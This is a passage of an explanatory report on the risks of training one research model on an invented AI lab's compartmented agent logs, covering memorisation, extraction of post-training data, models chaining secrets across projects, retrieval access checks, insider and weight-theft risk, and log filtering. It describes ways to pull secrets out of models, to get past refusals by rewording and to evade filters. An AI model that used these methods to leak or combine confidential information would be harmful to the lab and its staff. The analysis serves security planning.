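Thinking Machines uses a model's total loss on its first pass through supervised training data as an upper limit on the number of bits needed to memorise that data. The loss is usually around one bit per token, so the invented lab's 10 billion tokens would contain up to 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. A one-bit outcome for each of the 200,000 transcripts would supply 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, while the limit for the text is 50,000 times as large.

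| Training method | Tokens that produce gradients | Upper limit for the lab's year of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcripts | All | 10 billion bits |
| Fine-tuning with a mask | Those the agent wrote | 5.5 billion bits, if 45 per cent of the tokens are tool output |
| Synthetic rewrites | All tokens of the rewrites | 10 billion bits from the logs, restated many times |
| Outcome rewards | Those the model writes in new attempts | 200,000 bits, at one attempt per transcript |

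With 32 attempts at every logged task, the last figure would rise to 6.4 million bits, but that is less than a thousandth of the information in the text. The gap also grows as attempts get longer. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and still receive only one score.

The 25-kilobyte limit is not very reassuring, because valuable secrets can be very small. Identifying ALPINE's schedule among the 25 it tried takes only 4.6 bits. Actual training conveys far less information than the limit allows, but a secret this small needs only a tiny fraction of it. A model may also learn the schedule directly from rewards, without having read the recipe. If the lab rewards agents for getting good models out of little computing power, dropping the learning rate at 70 per cent will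 earn higher scores.

The limit also covers only what the update reveals about the reward, not traces of the prompt's text. If the model restates part of a confidential file during a successful attempt, the update makes that restatement more likely, so some of the file's contents can enter the weights along with the single bit about the reward.

Thinking Machines says its estimate may apply only to policy-gradient algorithms, the family described here. The estimate fails more clearly for other designs, such as those with intermediate rewards. In one of the replies to the argument collected on the web page *sft v rl* (2025), a researcher notes that these rewards let the information grow with the length of the attempt. An agent that received a separate pass or fail for each of 100 steps could get up to 100 bits. In another reply, a researcher points out that a less likely success provides more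 information, about 20 bits if the chance was one in a million and 3.3 bits if it was one in ten. But unlikely successes are so rare that the average for a pass-or-fail reward still cannot exceed one bit.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, is a bigger exception. *Iterative RandOpt* notes that it uses a supervised loss on every token. Fine-tuning a successor on transcripts that earlier agents wrote is distillation, even if those agents learned their skills from outcome rewards. Some reinforcement learning methods also add a loss for predicting tool output. Zhang and colleagues tested one called ECHO. A lab that used it on ALPINE's tasks would again be training on the contents of the files its agents opened.

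### Capacity and repetition

A model could in theory be too small to memorise most of the logs. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. A set of *N* sequences, each with *S* tokens drawn from a vocabulary of *V*, contains exactly *N* × *S* × log₂*V* bits. To find how much a model had memorised, the researchers took this total and subtracted the number of bits needed to encode the set with the trained model's help. The amount memorised rose as the data set grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

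*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, using invented facts, found about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 with random labels, so the figure depends on the task. The differences hardly matter for the invented lab, because its 10 billion bits would fill 2.8 billion parameters at the highest rate and 12.5 billion at the lowest, while leading models have more than a trillion. The weights also have to hold what the model learned from the rest of its training data, and the measurements come from much smaller models. Even so, the weights probably have room for ALPINE's recipe.

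Capacity does not determine which facts a model keeps. Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. Models trained on small data sets could complete every training passage from its first half, but those trained on large data sets did no better on training passages than on unseen ones. A typical passage that appears once in a huge data set therefore leaves little that anyone can extract word for word. ALPINE's recipe is different because it appears in 300 transcripts.

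Earlier research by Carlini and colleagues linked verbatim recall to repetition, model size and prompt length. Kandpal and colleagues, as cited in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026), reported that repetition has a disproportionate effect. The usual remedy is to remove duplicates, but this works poorly on research logs, where the same fact appears in differently worded notes and scripts.

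Of the two ALPINE and SUMMIT secrets, the model is much more likely to retain the recipe, which appears in 300 of the lab's transcripts, or 0.15 per cent. In the bank experiment, 16 appearances among 10,003 examples, or 0.16 per cent, were enough for a canary to reach maximum exposure when the source was hidden. Many of the 300 transcripts will show the recipe in the context, which weakens the effect. But if only one in ten restates it without the source in view, that still makes 30 appearances. The comparison is rough, because a fact takes up far less of a 50,000-token transcript than a code does of a short answer. But a recipe that staff discuss in many different ways is probably easier to learn than an arbitrary number.

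SUMMIT's finding appears only 4 times in 200,000 transcripts, so an employee probably won't be able to get it by asking the model. This conclusion is weaker than it may seem. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries with four appearances had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary in the run appeared four times, but the median rose to the maximum when the run also included more frequent canaries. Real logs mix rare and common facts, so they are more like the second case.

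Exposure also depends on when in training a fact appears. With a constant learning rate, eight appearances near the start gave a median exposure of 3.68, and eight near the end gave the maximum. When the learning rate shrank during training, the pattern reversed, with 8.76 for early appearances and 1.32 for late ones. A lab would therefore have to know when SUMMIT's four transcripts appeared in the run, and under what settings, before it could call the finding safe. Training on the logs three times would also increase the number of appearances from 4 to 12.

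Rewriting could change the order of the two secrets. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), by Yang and colleagues, introduced EntiGraph, a method for teaching a model the contents of a small collection of documents. A language model lists the people, things and ideas in the documents and writes many new texts about the connections between them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis that describes the same work, reports that the researchers turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. A model trained on the result answered questions without the documents and achieved 80 per cent of the improvement that access to them would have given.

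That is a 350-fold expansion. At the same rate, SUMMIT's four transcripts would become as much text as 1,400 transcripts, much of it about the finding. The rewrites would also state the finding without the original file in the context, which is the condition that favours memorisation. Expanding all the logs this way would produce 3.5 trillion tokens, so the lab would probably select what to rewrite. A rare and important result is an obvious choice, because the model would otherwise fail to learn it. The model could then recall SUMMIT's finding more easily than the recipe.

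### What researchers have recovered from post-training data

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after the main training run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared memorisation across its stages, using 6,554 synthetic programs and a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. They counted a program as memorised if the model continued it almost exactly and a control model that had not trained on the programs did not. The control matters because a good programmer can often guess the next line of code without having seen it.

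When the researchers fine-tuned the model directly on the ordinary examples, it memorised 17.6 per cent of them. In another run, they used the same examples to train a reward model, a separate model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning. The model trained with those scores memorised 0.9 per cent. The researchers had also planted 100 invented file paths containing personal names, each in about 15 examples. The fine-tuned model reproduced these paths in half of its completions, while the model trained with the reward model never did. When examples served only as prompts for reinforcement learning, the model memorised less than 0.5 per cent of them after 70 passes.

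However, with a method that learns from human preferences without a separate reward model, two other Google models memorised 18.2 and 19.5 per cent of the ordinary examples, about as much as with fine-tuning. A lab that trains on preferences therefore can't judge the risk without checking whether the loss applies to the sensitive text itself.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover post-training data on a large scale. They prompted OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, a million times with only the markers that open a user's turn. The model tended to produce text from post-training because developers introduce these markers at that stage. They then used a second model to convert each output and each of the 939,000 fine-tuning examples into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and looked for close matches. By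 a conservative estimate, they found ten times as much memorised material this way as with a letter-by-letter comparison. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a maths question and its solution but changed some of the wrong answers in the multiple-choice list.

For research secrets, a match in meaning is the more relevant measure, since a rival can use a paraphrased recipe. It is also weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model that has learned the style of a data set may produce similar questions without having retained any particular one. The extracted data was still useful for training. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples, and it came close to one trained on the originals in most tests. It scored 78 per cent on school maths problems, compared with 74 for the model trained on the originals, but only 50 per cent on following precise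 instructions, compared with 66.

The team also recovered training questions word for word from a model trained with reinforcement learning. For some questions, the probability that the model would produce them rose from 10⁻¹¹ before that training to 10⁻⁵ after it. Barbero and colleagues could not explain the mechanism. The result fits the earlier point that the one-bit limit does not cover traces of the prompt. It is also consistent with Pappu's low rates, because a tiny probability rarely produces a full quotation even after a large increase.

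The extraction method requires control over the markers, which companies normally don't give outside customers. Researchers inside a lab often work with models more directly, so a merged model might be easier for SUMMIT's researchers to attack than for users of the public website.

Reinforcement learning can also change behaviour in ways that tests for memorised text don't detect. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, planted markers in documents and rewarded answers to them in an unusual style, such as a string of emoji. They trained 100 models, half of them with access to the documents. They identified 67 per cent of the models that had used the documents by checking how strongly the markers encouraged the style, and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others. A model trained on ALPINE's tasks might likewise learn to delay the drop in learning rate without being able to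 quote the recipe.

Labs commonly fine-tune a model first and then apply reinforcement learning, which can affect what the model memorised during fine-tuning. Pappu and colleagues found that 43 to 47 per cent of the ordinary examples memorised in fine-tuning were still memorised after reinforcement learning. The memorisation rate for file paths did not change when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point, but it fell from 54.8 to 12.6 per cent when the penalty was weak.

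Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model, to answer 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses. The share of a set of real email addresses from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, that the model could recall rose from 15.5 per cent before this training to 37 per cent after it. The model never produced any of 100 invented addresses, so it had not simply become better at guessing.

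The results may differ because the training rewarded different things. Pappu and colleagues rewarded code that people would prefer, while Zhang and Mireshghallah rewarded recalling facts from memory and applied no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A lab would also want its research model to recall facts. If it tested for ALPINE's recipe after fine-tuning and found nothing, it would have to test again after reinforcement learning, even if that stage used no ALPINE material.

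## How a merged model combines secrets and widens access to them

A merged model can repeat ALPINE's recipe to people outside ALPINE, and can combine it with another compartment's secret to reach a conclusion that no team's logs contain. An auditor can check for repetition by asking the model about each of ALPINE's known secrets, but that list won't include a conclusion nobody has written down.

### An unannounced design choice

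ALPINE's recipe lowers the learning rate once a run has used 70 per cent of its data. Suppose SUMMIT has found that a model learns most from a small collection of carefully checked science text if it trains on that text just after the learning rate drops, and that few transcripts mention this finding. SUMMIT's staff don't know when ALPINE lowers the learning rate, and ALPINE's staff have never heard of the collection.

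All the lab's researchers know that the next training run will use 20 trillion tokens. Combined with SUMMIT's finding, this secret implies that the lab will hold back the science text until the run has used 14 trillion tokens. Only the few people planning the run know about this choice. The inference could be wrong, because the lab may have a reason to ignore the finding, but a rival would learn more from the inference than from either fact alone.

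How much the model must recall depends on what the user already knows. A SUMMIT employee can type her own team's finding into the prompt, so the model only has to supply ALPINE's figure. For someone in a third compartment, the model has to recall both. If it recalled ALPINE's figure in 90 per cent of attempts and SUMMIT's finding in 10 per cent, and the two were independent, it would recall both in only 9 per cent. A secret that the model rarely recalls is therefore also hard to combine with other facts, unless the user already knows it.

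### Conclusions from scattered evidence

Some conclusions depend on thousands of small observations instead of two facts. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues ran the founding experiments on this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They wanted to know whether a model can still learn a dangerous fact that its developer deleted from the training data, using hints that remain in other documents.

In their best-known task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 statements about the distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". The five places were Paris (City 50337), São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but no statement gave their real names. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't identify a place from a nearby city, and added noise to the distances so that it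 couldn't match them to memorised figures.

After training, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. It also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57 per cent when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. Results on the other four tasks were mixed.

| Task | What the training examples showed | What the model had to work out | Result |
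|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of weighted coins | How often each coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but the model's probabilities distinguished a 70 per cent coin from an 80 per cent coin in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with random names | Each function's definition | Correct definitions for most of the simple functions, but trouble with more complex ones |
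| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions, without names | Which two functions produced them | Poor, though better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden ones and zeros were odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the correct value an average probability of 80 per cent |

The model must have pooled evidence across examples in the coin task, because telling a coin with a 70 per cent bias from one with an 80 per cent bias with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, produced similar results on the parity task.

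ALPINE's logs contain a lot of this kind of evidence. Training software prints the current learning rate every few hundred steps, so the printed values would reveal the drop even if the lab deleted every sentence that mentions the 70 per cent mark. A model might learn the schedule from many partial printouts, none of which shows a whole run.

The experiments made the task easier than it would be with a lab's logs. The model saw about 5,000 statements on each hidden city and little else, whereas research logs contain a great deal of irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues judged in 2024 that current models were unlikely to draw such conclusions where it mattered for safety. They had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 did better, which suggests that today's much stronger models would do better still, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

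### Joining two separate facts

The inference about the science text differs in structure because the model has to chain two statements it learned from separate documents. There is much weaker evidence that models can do this.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, invented people with birth years between 1991 and 2010 and fine-tuned models on facts about them. One fact might give a person's birth year, and another might say that a second person was born in the same year. They then asked the models for the second person's birth year. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their main model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

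| What the model had to infer | Guessing | Facts in separate training texts | Facts side by side in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two people share a birth year, from each one's year | 50 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100 |
| One person's birth year, from another's year and the fact that they share it | 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Whether two people share a birth year, from each one's link to a third | 50 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 |

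The model did well when the facts were in the prompt, so it could do the reasoning, but it failed when it had to recall them from its weights. Four other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters failed in the same way.

Larger models did no better in a similar test. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used 693 invented chains of two facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains, the training data also included the combined question for practice. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts. They learned these facts, but when the researchers asked where Russ's spouse was born and required an immediate answer, all four models, including GPT-4o, did no better than chance. When the models could reason step by step, they answered well.

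Two changes let the models combine facts without written reasoning. The first was putting both facts in the same training document. Hu and colleagues had found almost no benefit from this, perhaps because their models had no practice questions in that test. The second was using a fact the model already knew from its general training. Balesni and colleagues taught a small Llama 3 model that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly.

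The invented lab's model will therefore probably combine ALPINE's recipe with published research more easily than with SUMMIT's finding, and a few documents from people who work across compartments could matter a great deal. If the group planning the next run discussed both facts in a single session, and the lab trained on that transcript, the facts would appear together in the model's training data.

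### Why written reasoning helps

A standard language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers once for each token it writes. Suppose a user asks how far into the run the lab will introduce the science text, and the model must answer without writing out any steps first. It has to retrieve SUMMIT's finding, "when the learning rate drops", and then use that to look up ALPINE's figure in the layers that remain. If earlier layers store ALPINE's figure, the model has already passed them by the time it needs the figure.

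The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues forced a model to store the first fact of each chain in lower layers and the second in higher ones, and it still failed to combine them. They suggest that the model represents the linking item in two incompatible ways. It learns to produce "Hay" as an answer when trained on the first fact, and to look up "Hay" as a name when trained on the second. The internal pattern that works for producing the word may be useless for looking it up.

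The model avoids both difficulties if it writes out the intermediate step. Once it has written "when the learning rate drops", those words are part of its input for the next token. It can then look up ALPINE's figure as if the user had asked for it directly, so it answers two ordinary questions in turn instead of linking the two facts internally.

This works only if the model can answer each of the ordinary questions. Hu and colleagues trained their model to state the relevant facts before answering. Accuracy rose to 93.5 per cent on questions that compared two birth years, but stayed close to chance on the other two patterns because the model never correctly recalled who was linked to whom. They relate this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot go from B to A. A user might therefore get the right answer from a merged model by asking when the learning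 rate drops, but not by asking what happens at the 70 per cent mark.

Research agents normally write out long reasoning before they answer, so a lab gets little protection from a model's failure to combine facts without written reasoning. The lab could forbid written reasoning, but the agents would then be much worse at research. One security advantage of written reasoning is that monitoring software can detect ALPINE's figure in it and block the answer.

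### Newer models and looped designs

Small models still do poorly at silent reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored at best about 50 per cent on a very simple two-step question where guessing would score 33 per cent. The prompt contained all the facts, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the advantage over guessing.

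GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models, can often chain four or five facts from general knowledge without writing out the intermediate steps, while GPT-4 usually failed with two. The models learned these facts in their main training, so the result doesn't show that Astra could chain two secrets from a later round of fine-tuning in the same way. But it makes the failures of 2024 a poor guide to what a lab's best model can do.

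Part of the improvement may come from Astra's looped design. A looped model runs its input through the same layers several times, so a fact that was out of reach after the first pass is available again on the next. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this on small models trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The training data also included many two-step combinations of facts, but 5 per cent of the facts appeared in none of them. Ordinary models learned those 5 per cent but never learned to combine them. A model that ran its four layers twice learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one that ran its layers four times needed about 2,000.

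The held-out facts resemble secrets in separate compartments, which appear in the logs separately but never together. An experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why ordinary models fail on the held-out facts. In the paper's eight-layer model, the lower layers correctly worked out the intermediate result, but the upper layers could not use it for a second lookup because training on single facts had taught them only to turn a finished answer into a word. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers largely solved the problem.

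A lab wouldn't train on its logs thousands of times, and real secrets are much messier than invented facts. *DiscoLoop* (2026) points out that the 5 per cent came from the same network of facts as the rest of the data, whereas two compartments may have little in common. A looped design would not help a model retain SUMMIT's finding. According to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), looped models store about as much information in their weights as other models. They may only be better at using it.

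### Recognising a project from its results

A user may also have a result and want to know what produced it. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied this kind of inference in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of how three invented chatbots behave. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviors.

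The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of the habits, and asked for its name. After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin in at least 84 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent with no earlier replies. It did not reliably recognise the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini recognised none of the three.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models step by step to use more words that begin with vowels. A GPT-4o model that had read the descriptions reached a rate of about 50 per cent after four rounds, while one that had not read them took seven. This suggests that a merged model could also learn a behaviour faster if its logs describe that behaviour.

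At the invented lab, a company-wide presentation might include a chart of a model's error falling sharply late in training. A SUMMIT employee could paste the chart into a merged model and ask what caused the fall. The model could recognise the effect of ALPINE's learning-rate drop, even if the employee did not know that ALPINE existed and typed no word that a filter would look for. The evidence for this is thin, since only one of three chatbots clearly succeeded, but it suggests that a list of forbidden questions would not be enough.

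### What a retrieval system can check

A retrieval system can check each document's tag against the user's permissions before the model sees the document. If *K*(*d*) is the set of compartments on a document's label and *K*(*u*) the set to which the user has access, the system passes on a document only if

*K*(*d*) ⊆ *K*(*u*).

When a SUMMIT employee asks about the learning rate, the recipe's set is {ALPINE} and hers is {SUMMIT}, so the system withholds the recipe. With a merged model, the lab can use the test only to grant or deny access to the whole model, not to part of what its weights contain.

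Checking at the moment of use has other advantages. If a researcher leaves ALPINE on Tuesday, the store can refuse her requests from then on. The lab can delete the file if it withdraws the recipe. The system can also record which documents it used for each answer, so an investigator can find out who received the recipe. An investigator reading a merged model's logs would see the question and the answer, but not whether the answer came from ALPINE's transcripts, a published paper or a good guess.

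Retrieval has weaknesses too. A mistagged document passes the check, as does an untagged summary. If the search software runs under an account that can read everything, it protects nothing unless it also checks the rights of the person asking. A user with access to both ALPINE and SUMMIT could get both facts and combine them, and in the tests by Hu and colleagues, models combined facts much better when the facts were in the prompt than when the models had to recall them from their weights. The check is worthless if the lab has already used the same logs to train the model that reads the documents.

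With retrieval, the lab would also lose some of the benefits it wants from training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the model essentially failed on the hidden cities, the coins and the parity task. The model couldn't reason in writing, and newer models can read far longer prompts, so the gap is probably smaller now. But a pattern spread over 200,000 transcripts is still hard to find by fetching a few at a time. Retrieval therefore works well when an employee needs a particular fact, but it is a poor substitute for training if the lab wants its model to develop better research judgement.

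### From 15 people to 600

Before the lab trains the merged model, 15 people can read ALPINE's files. Afterwards, all 600 employees, 40 times as many people, can query a model that may have learned the files' contents. If each person's access to one compartment counts once, the company-wide total rises from 600 (40 compartments × 15 people) to 24,000 (40 compartments × 600 people), including possible access through the model.

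A small risk per person becomes large at that scale. Suppose each employee has a one in 1,000 chance per year of passing secrets to an outsider, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one person with access does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 per cent for the original team, and

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45 per cent for the whole company.

The second figure overstates the danger to any one secret, because the person would have to know what to ask and the model would have to answer correctly. It also leaves out stolen passwords. An attacker who took over a SUMMIT account could already read SUMMIT's files, and could now also question the model about the other 39 compartments.

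The theft of the weights raises a different problem. A thief who breaks into one compartment gets one fortieth of the lab's secrets, or 2.5 per cent, if they are evenly spread. A thief who steals the merged model's weights gets whatever the model retained from all 40. With 100 secrets in each compartment, the first thief gets 100. If *r* is the share of secrets that someone could extract from the weights, the second gets 4,000*r*, and the two thefts are equally bad when

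4,000*r* = 100, so *r* = 2.5 per cent.

A thief would therefore get more secrets from a model that retained more than one in 40 than from a single compartment. If the model retained 10 per cent, the thief would get 400. These would be less complete than a compartment's files, and some would be mixed with plausible errors that the thief would have to test for. But the model would probably retain the secrets that many sessions mention, which are likely to be among the most useful. The thief could also question the model for months without leaving a record on the lab's servers.

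### Auditing for secrets the model doesn't volunteer

Asking a model about a secret is a weak test, because the model may know it and still not say it. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of training data inside the model. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated text through both versions and recorded the activations, the numbers that a layer produces while the model processes text. They then calculated

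δ = *h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original),

where *h* is the activation in a middle layer, and averaged it over the texts for each of the first five tokens.

The difference often revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to that subject. The researchers translated the difference into the words it most resembled. They also added an enlarged version of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. One model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something close to a cake recipe. The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

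Six of the 33 came from Cywiński and colleagues, who had trained models to play a guessing game in which they give hints about a word but never say it. According to Minder and colleagues, Cywiński's team showed in 2025 that methods for examining a model's internals can reveal such hidden knowledge. Training a merged model to refuse questions about ALPINE may therefore not protect the recipe from someone who steals the weights, because the thief can examine the model's internals too.

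Finding no trace in such an audit would not prove much either. The traces seem to arise because all the fine-tuning examples share a theme, and they mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed in ordinary text. A merged model learns from 40 compartments at once, so ALPINE's trace may be too faint to find. The comparison might reveal only the well-known fact that the lab trained the model on AI research.

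A lab can get better evidence by extending the canary method to pairs of planted secrets. It could put one invented fact in ALPINE's logs and a matching one in SUMMIT's, then train the model and ask it questions that require both. It should ask with and without written reasoning, and with one of the facts in the prompt, because some users will already know one. A control model trained on only one fact from each pair would show how often guessing succeeds.

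Even a thorough audit would cover only a sample of the possible combinations. If each of 40 compartments holds 100 secrets, there are 4,000 secrets to test individually but 7.8 million pairs from different compartments. Most pairs imply nothing new, and the auditor would need someone who knows both projects to identify those that do. Compartments are meant to limit how many people have that knowledge.

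### The comparison with senior researchers

Managers who want a merged model can reasonably reply that a lab's chief scientist already knows the secrets of many projects, and that nobody regards this as a security failure. Combining those secrets is part of the job. Someone has to notice that ALPINE's schedule and SUMMIT's science text belong together, or the lab will waste computing power on a worse model. If the merged model finds that combination sooner, the lab gets the benefit it wanted from merging.

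This is a strong argument for having some system that can see across projects, but a weaker one for giving 600 people access to it. A chief scientist who gets a question from SUMMIT considers who is asking and why, and can decide to give a partial answer, as the ALPINE researcher did with Dr. Chen's summary. A lab can train a model to refuse, but the model can't reliably determine what each user is allowed to hear. A user who gets a refusal can also try a thousand other wordings overnight, whereas a senior researcher would notice the second or third attempt.

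The larger difference is that a model can be copied. A rival who copies the weights can run the model on many machines at once, and the lab may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. Recruiting the chief scientist gets the rival only one person, who has forgotten many of the details and whose absence the lab will notice.

The model is easier to monitor than a chief scientist, because a lab can record every question put to the model, but nobody records what the scientist says over lunch. These records would help an investigator find an employee who asked about ALPINE every day for a month. They would help much less with a single innocent question whose answer happened to contain the recipe.

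The obvious compromise is to let only senior staff use the model. Suppose ten people already have access to all 40 compartments. If only they can query the merged model, nobody gains access to anything new, and the model complies with the high-water-mark rule. At the same one in 1,000 risk per person, the chance that one of them leaks secrets in a given year is about 1 per cent, and they could have done so without the model.

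Restricting the users doesn't make the weights less valuable to a thief, though a model with ten users can run on a few isolated machines, which are easier to guard. The model's output can also still carry secrets from one project to another. If a director asks the model to plan an experiment for SUMMIT, the plan may include ALPINE's 70 per cent figure without mentioning ALPINE, and the director has to notice this before sending it on. If the lab instead lets the model direct agents across all its projects, someone has to make the same check thousands of times a day, which is more than ten people can do. Even limiting the model to ten users would be hard at RAND's level 5, because staff of the most sensitive compartments are allowed to work in only one.

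The other 590 employees, who do most of the research, would get no direct benefit from the model. A lab could serve some of them by merging fewer compartments. A model trained on ALPINE, SUMMIT and one related project would serve 45 people, and a stolen copy would expose at most 3 compartments instead of 40. Each of the 45 could still question it about two projects whose files they can't open, unless the lab first decided that they needed to know.

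## Filtering the logs and limiting what training retains

A lab that wants one research model for all 600 staff can try to keep secrets out of the weights. It can remove the secrets from the logs before training, or change the training so that no single part of the logs has much influence on the model.

### Four ways to filter

The coarsest method is to leave out whole compartments. Leaving out ALPINE's 5,000 transcripts would remove only 2.5 per cent of the invented lab's logs, but the model would learn nothing from those transcripts, which record the work of the lab's specialists in training runs. Leaving out the ten most sensitive compartments would remove a quarter of the logs. This method needs only the tags, so it is easy to check, but it does not remove information that has already left the compartment, such as the summary for Dr. Chen, which SUMMIT's transcripts may quote.

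The lab could instead drop individual transcripts that appear to contain a secret. If it has 4,000 secrets and each appears in an average of 50 transcripts, there are 200,000 appearances, or an average of one per transcript. If these were spread at random, about 37 per cent of the transcripts would contain no secret, and a perfect filter would drop the other 63 per cent. Real secrets cluster, so the filter would probably drop fewer transcripts, but they would come from the sessions in which researchers made the most progress.

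Redaction removes only the sensitive passages, so the model can still learn from a crash, its diagnosis and the corrected line. But readers may be able to infer the secret from the surrounding text. In the ALPINE session with six test runs, a redacted transcript might show drops in the learning rate at 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 per cent, and at a sixth point that is blacked out but described as the best. Most readers would guess 70. Replacing the hidden number with a false one would protect the secret better, but the model would then learn from results that don't match the settings.

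The most fine-grained method is to have another model rewrite each transcript as a general lesson, while the facts stay in documents that only authorised users can open. The ALPINE session might become advice to check a script's arithmetic after an early crash and to restart only the run that failed. The successor model learns the skill and looks up the recipe when the user has permission. The lessons leave out the exact error messages and measurements. They also have to leave out some research judgement, because skills and facts overlap. For example, "try late drops before early ones" is useful general advice, but it is also half of ALPINE's secret. The rewriting model has to read the full transcripts, so each compartment would need its own copy of that model.

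### Why research secrets get past ordinary filters

Filters for personal data and passwords work because what they look for has a recognisable form. A credit card number has a standard length and a check digit. An access key is a long string of random characters, which rarely occurs in ordinary text. Names are harder to detect, but a language model can usually identify one without any information about the person.

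ALPINE's secret is the number 0.70 in a training script. In another script, 0.70 may be the share of data a team trains on, or a setting copied from a public tutorial. Some secrets involve no unusual text. If ALPINE uses one of two published methods, the secret is which one, and both names appear in public papers. If the team found that a default setting works best, the code may not mention the setting.

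A filter can find such secrets only if someone specifies them. A list for the whole lab would have 4,000 entries and would be one of the most valuable documents the lab owned. A classifier trained on that list would be a small merged model. Each compartment could respect need-to-know by filtering its own logs with its own list. But then only SUMMIT's filter would check SUMMIT's transcripts, and it would have no entry for ALPINE's recipe.

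Teams also often need weeks of runs to discover that a setting matters, so the first transcripts containing a secret predate its entry on any list of secrets to filter. The lab would have to filter its old logs again after every new entry. Even then, the rates printed in the tool output might reveal the learning-rate schedule.

### What a 99 per cent filter lets through

Suppose a filter misses each transcript that contains a secret with probability *m*, independently of the others. If *n* transcripts contain the secret, the chance that at least one gets through is

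1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

| Share the filter catches | Average number of the recipe's 300 transcripts that get through | Chance that at least one of the 300 gets through | The same chance for SUMMIT's finding, in 4 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | almost 100% | 34% |
| 99% | 3 | 95% | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 26% | 0.4% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 3% | 0.04% |

To keep the chance of the recipe getting through below 1 per cent, the filter would have to catch about 99.997 per cent of the transcripts that contain it. Redaction is even harder, because it has to find every statement of the secret. With three statements per transcript there are 900 to find, and a filter that catches 99 per cent of them misses nine on average.

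In practice, a filter's misses are correlated. If the recipe appears in 30 of the 300 transcripts as "the usual schedule", with the drop given as a step number, a filter that misses one of them will probably miss all 30. Correlation lowers the chance that anything gets through, but when something does, many copies get through together, which makes memorisation more likely. A filter that also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless transcripts would drop about 2,000 of them to remove 297 that contain the recipe.

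The model does not necessarily learn anything from a copy that the filter misses. A 99 per cent filter misses three copies of the recipe on average, and the model probably won't recall SUMMIT's finding from four copies. The filter could therefore make the recipe hard to extract, even though it misses at least one copy 19 times in 20.

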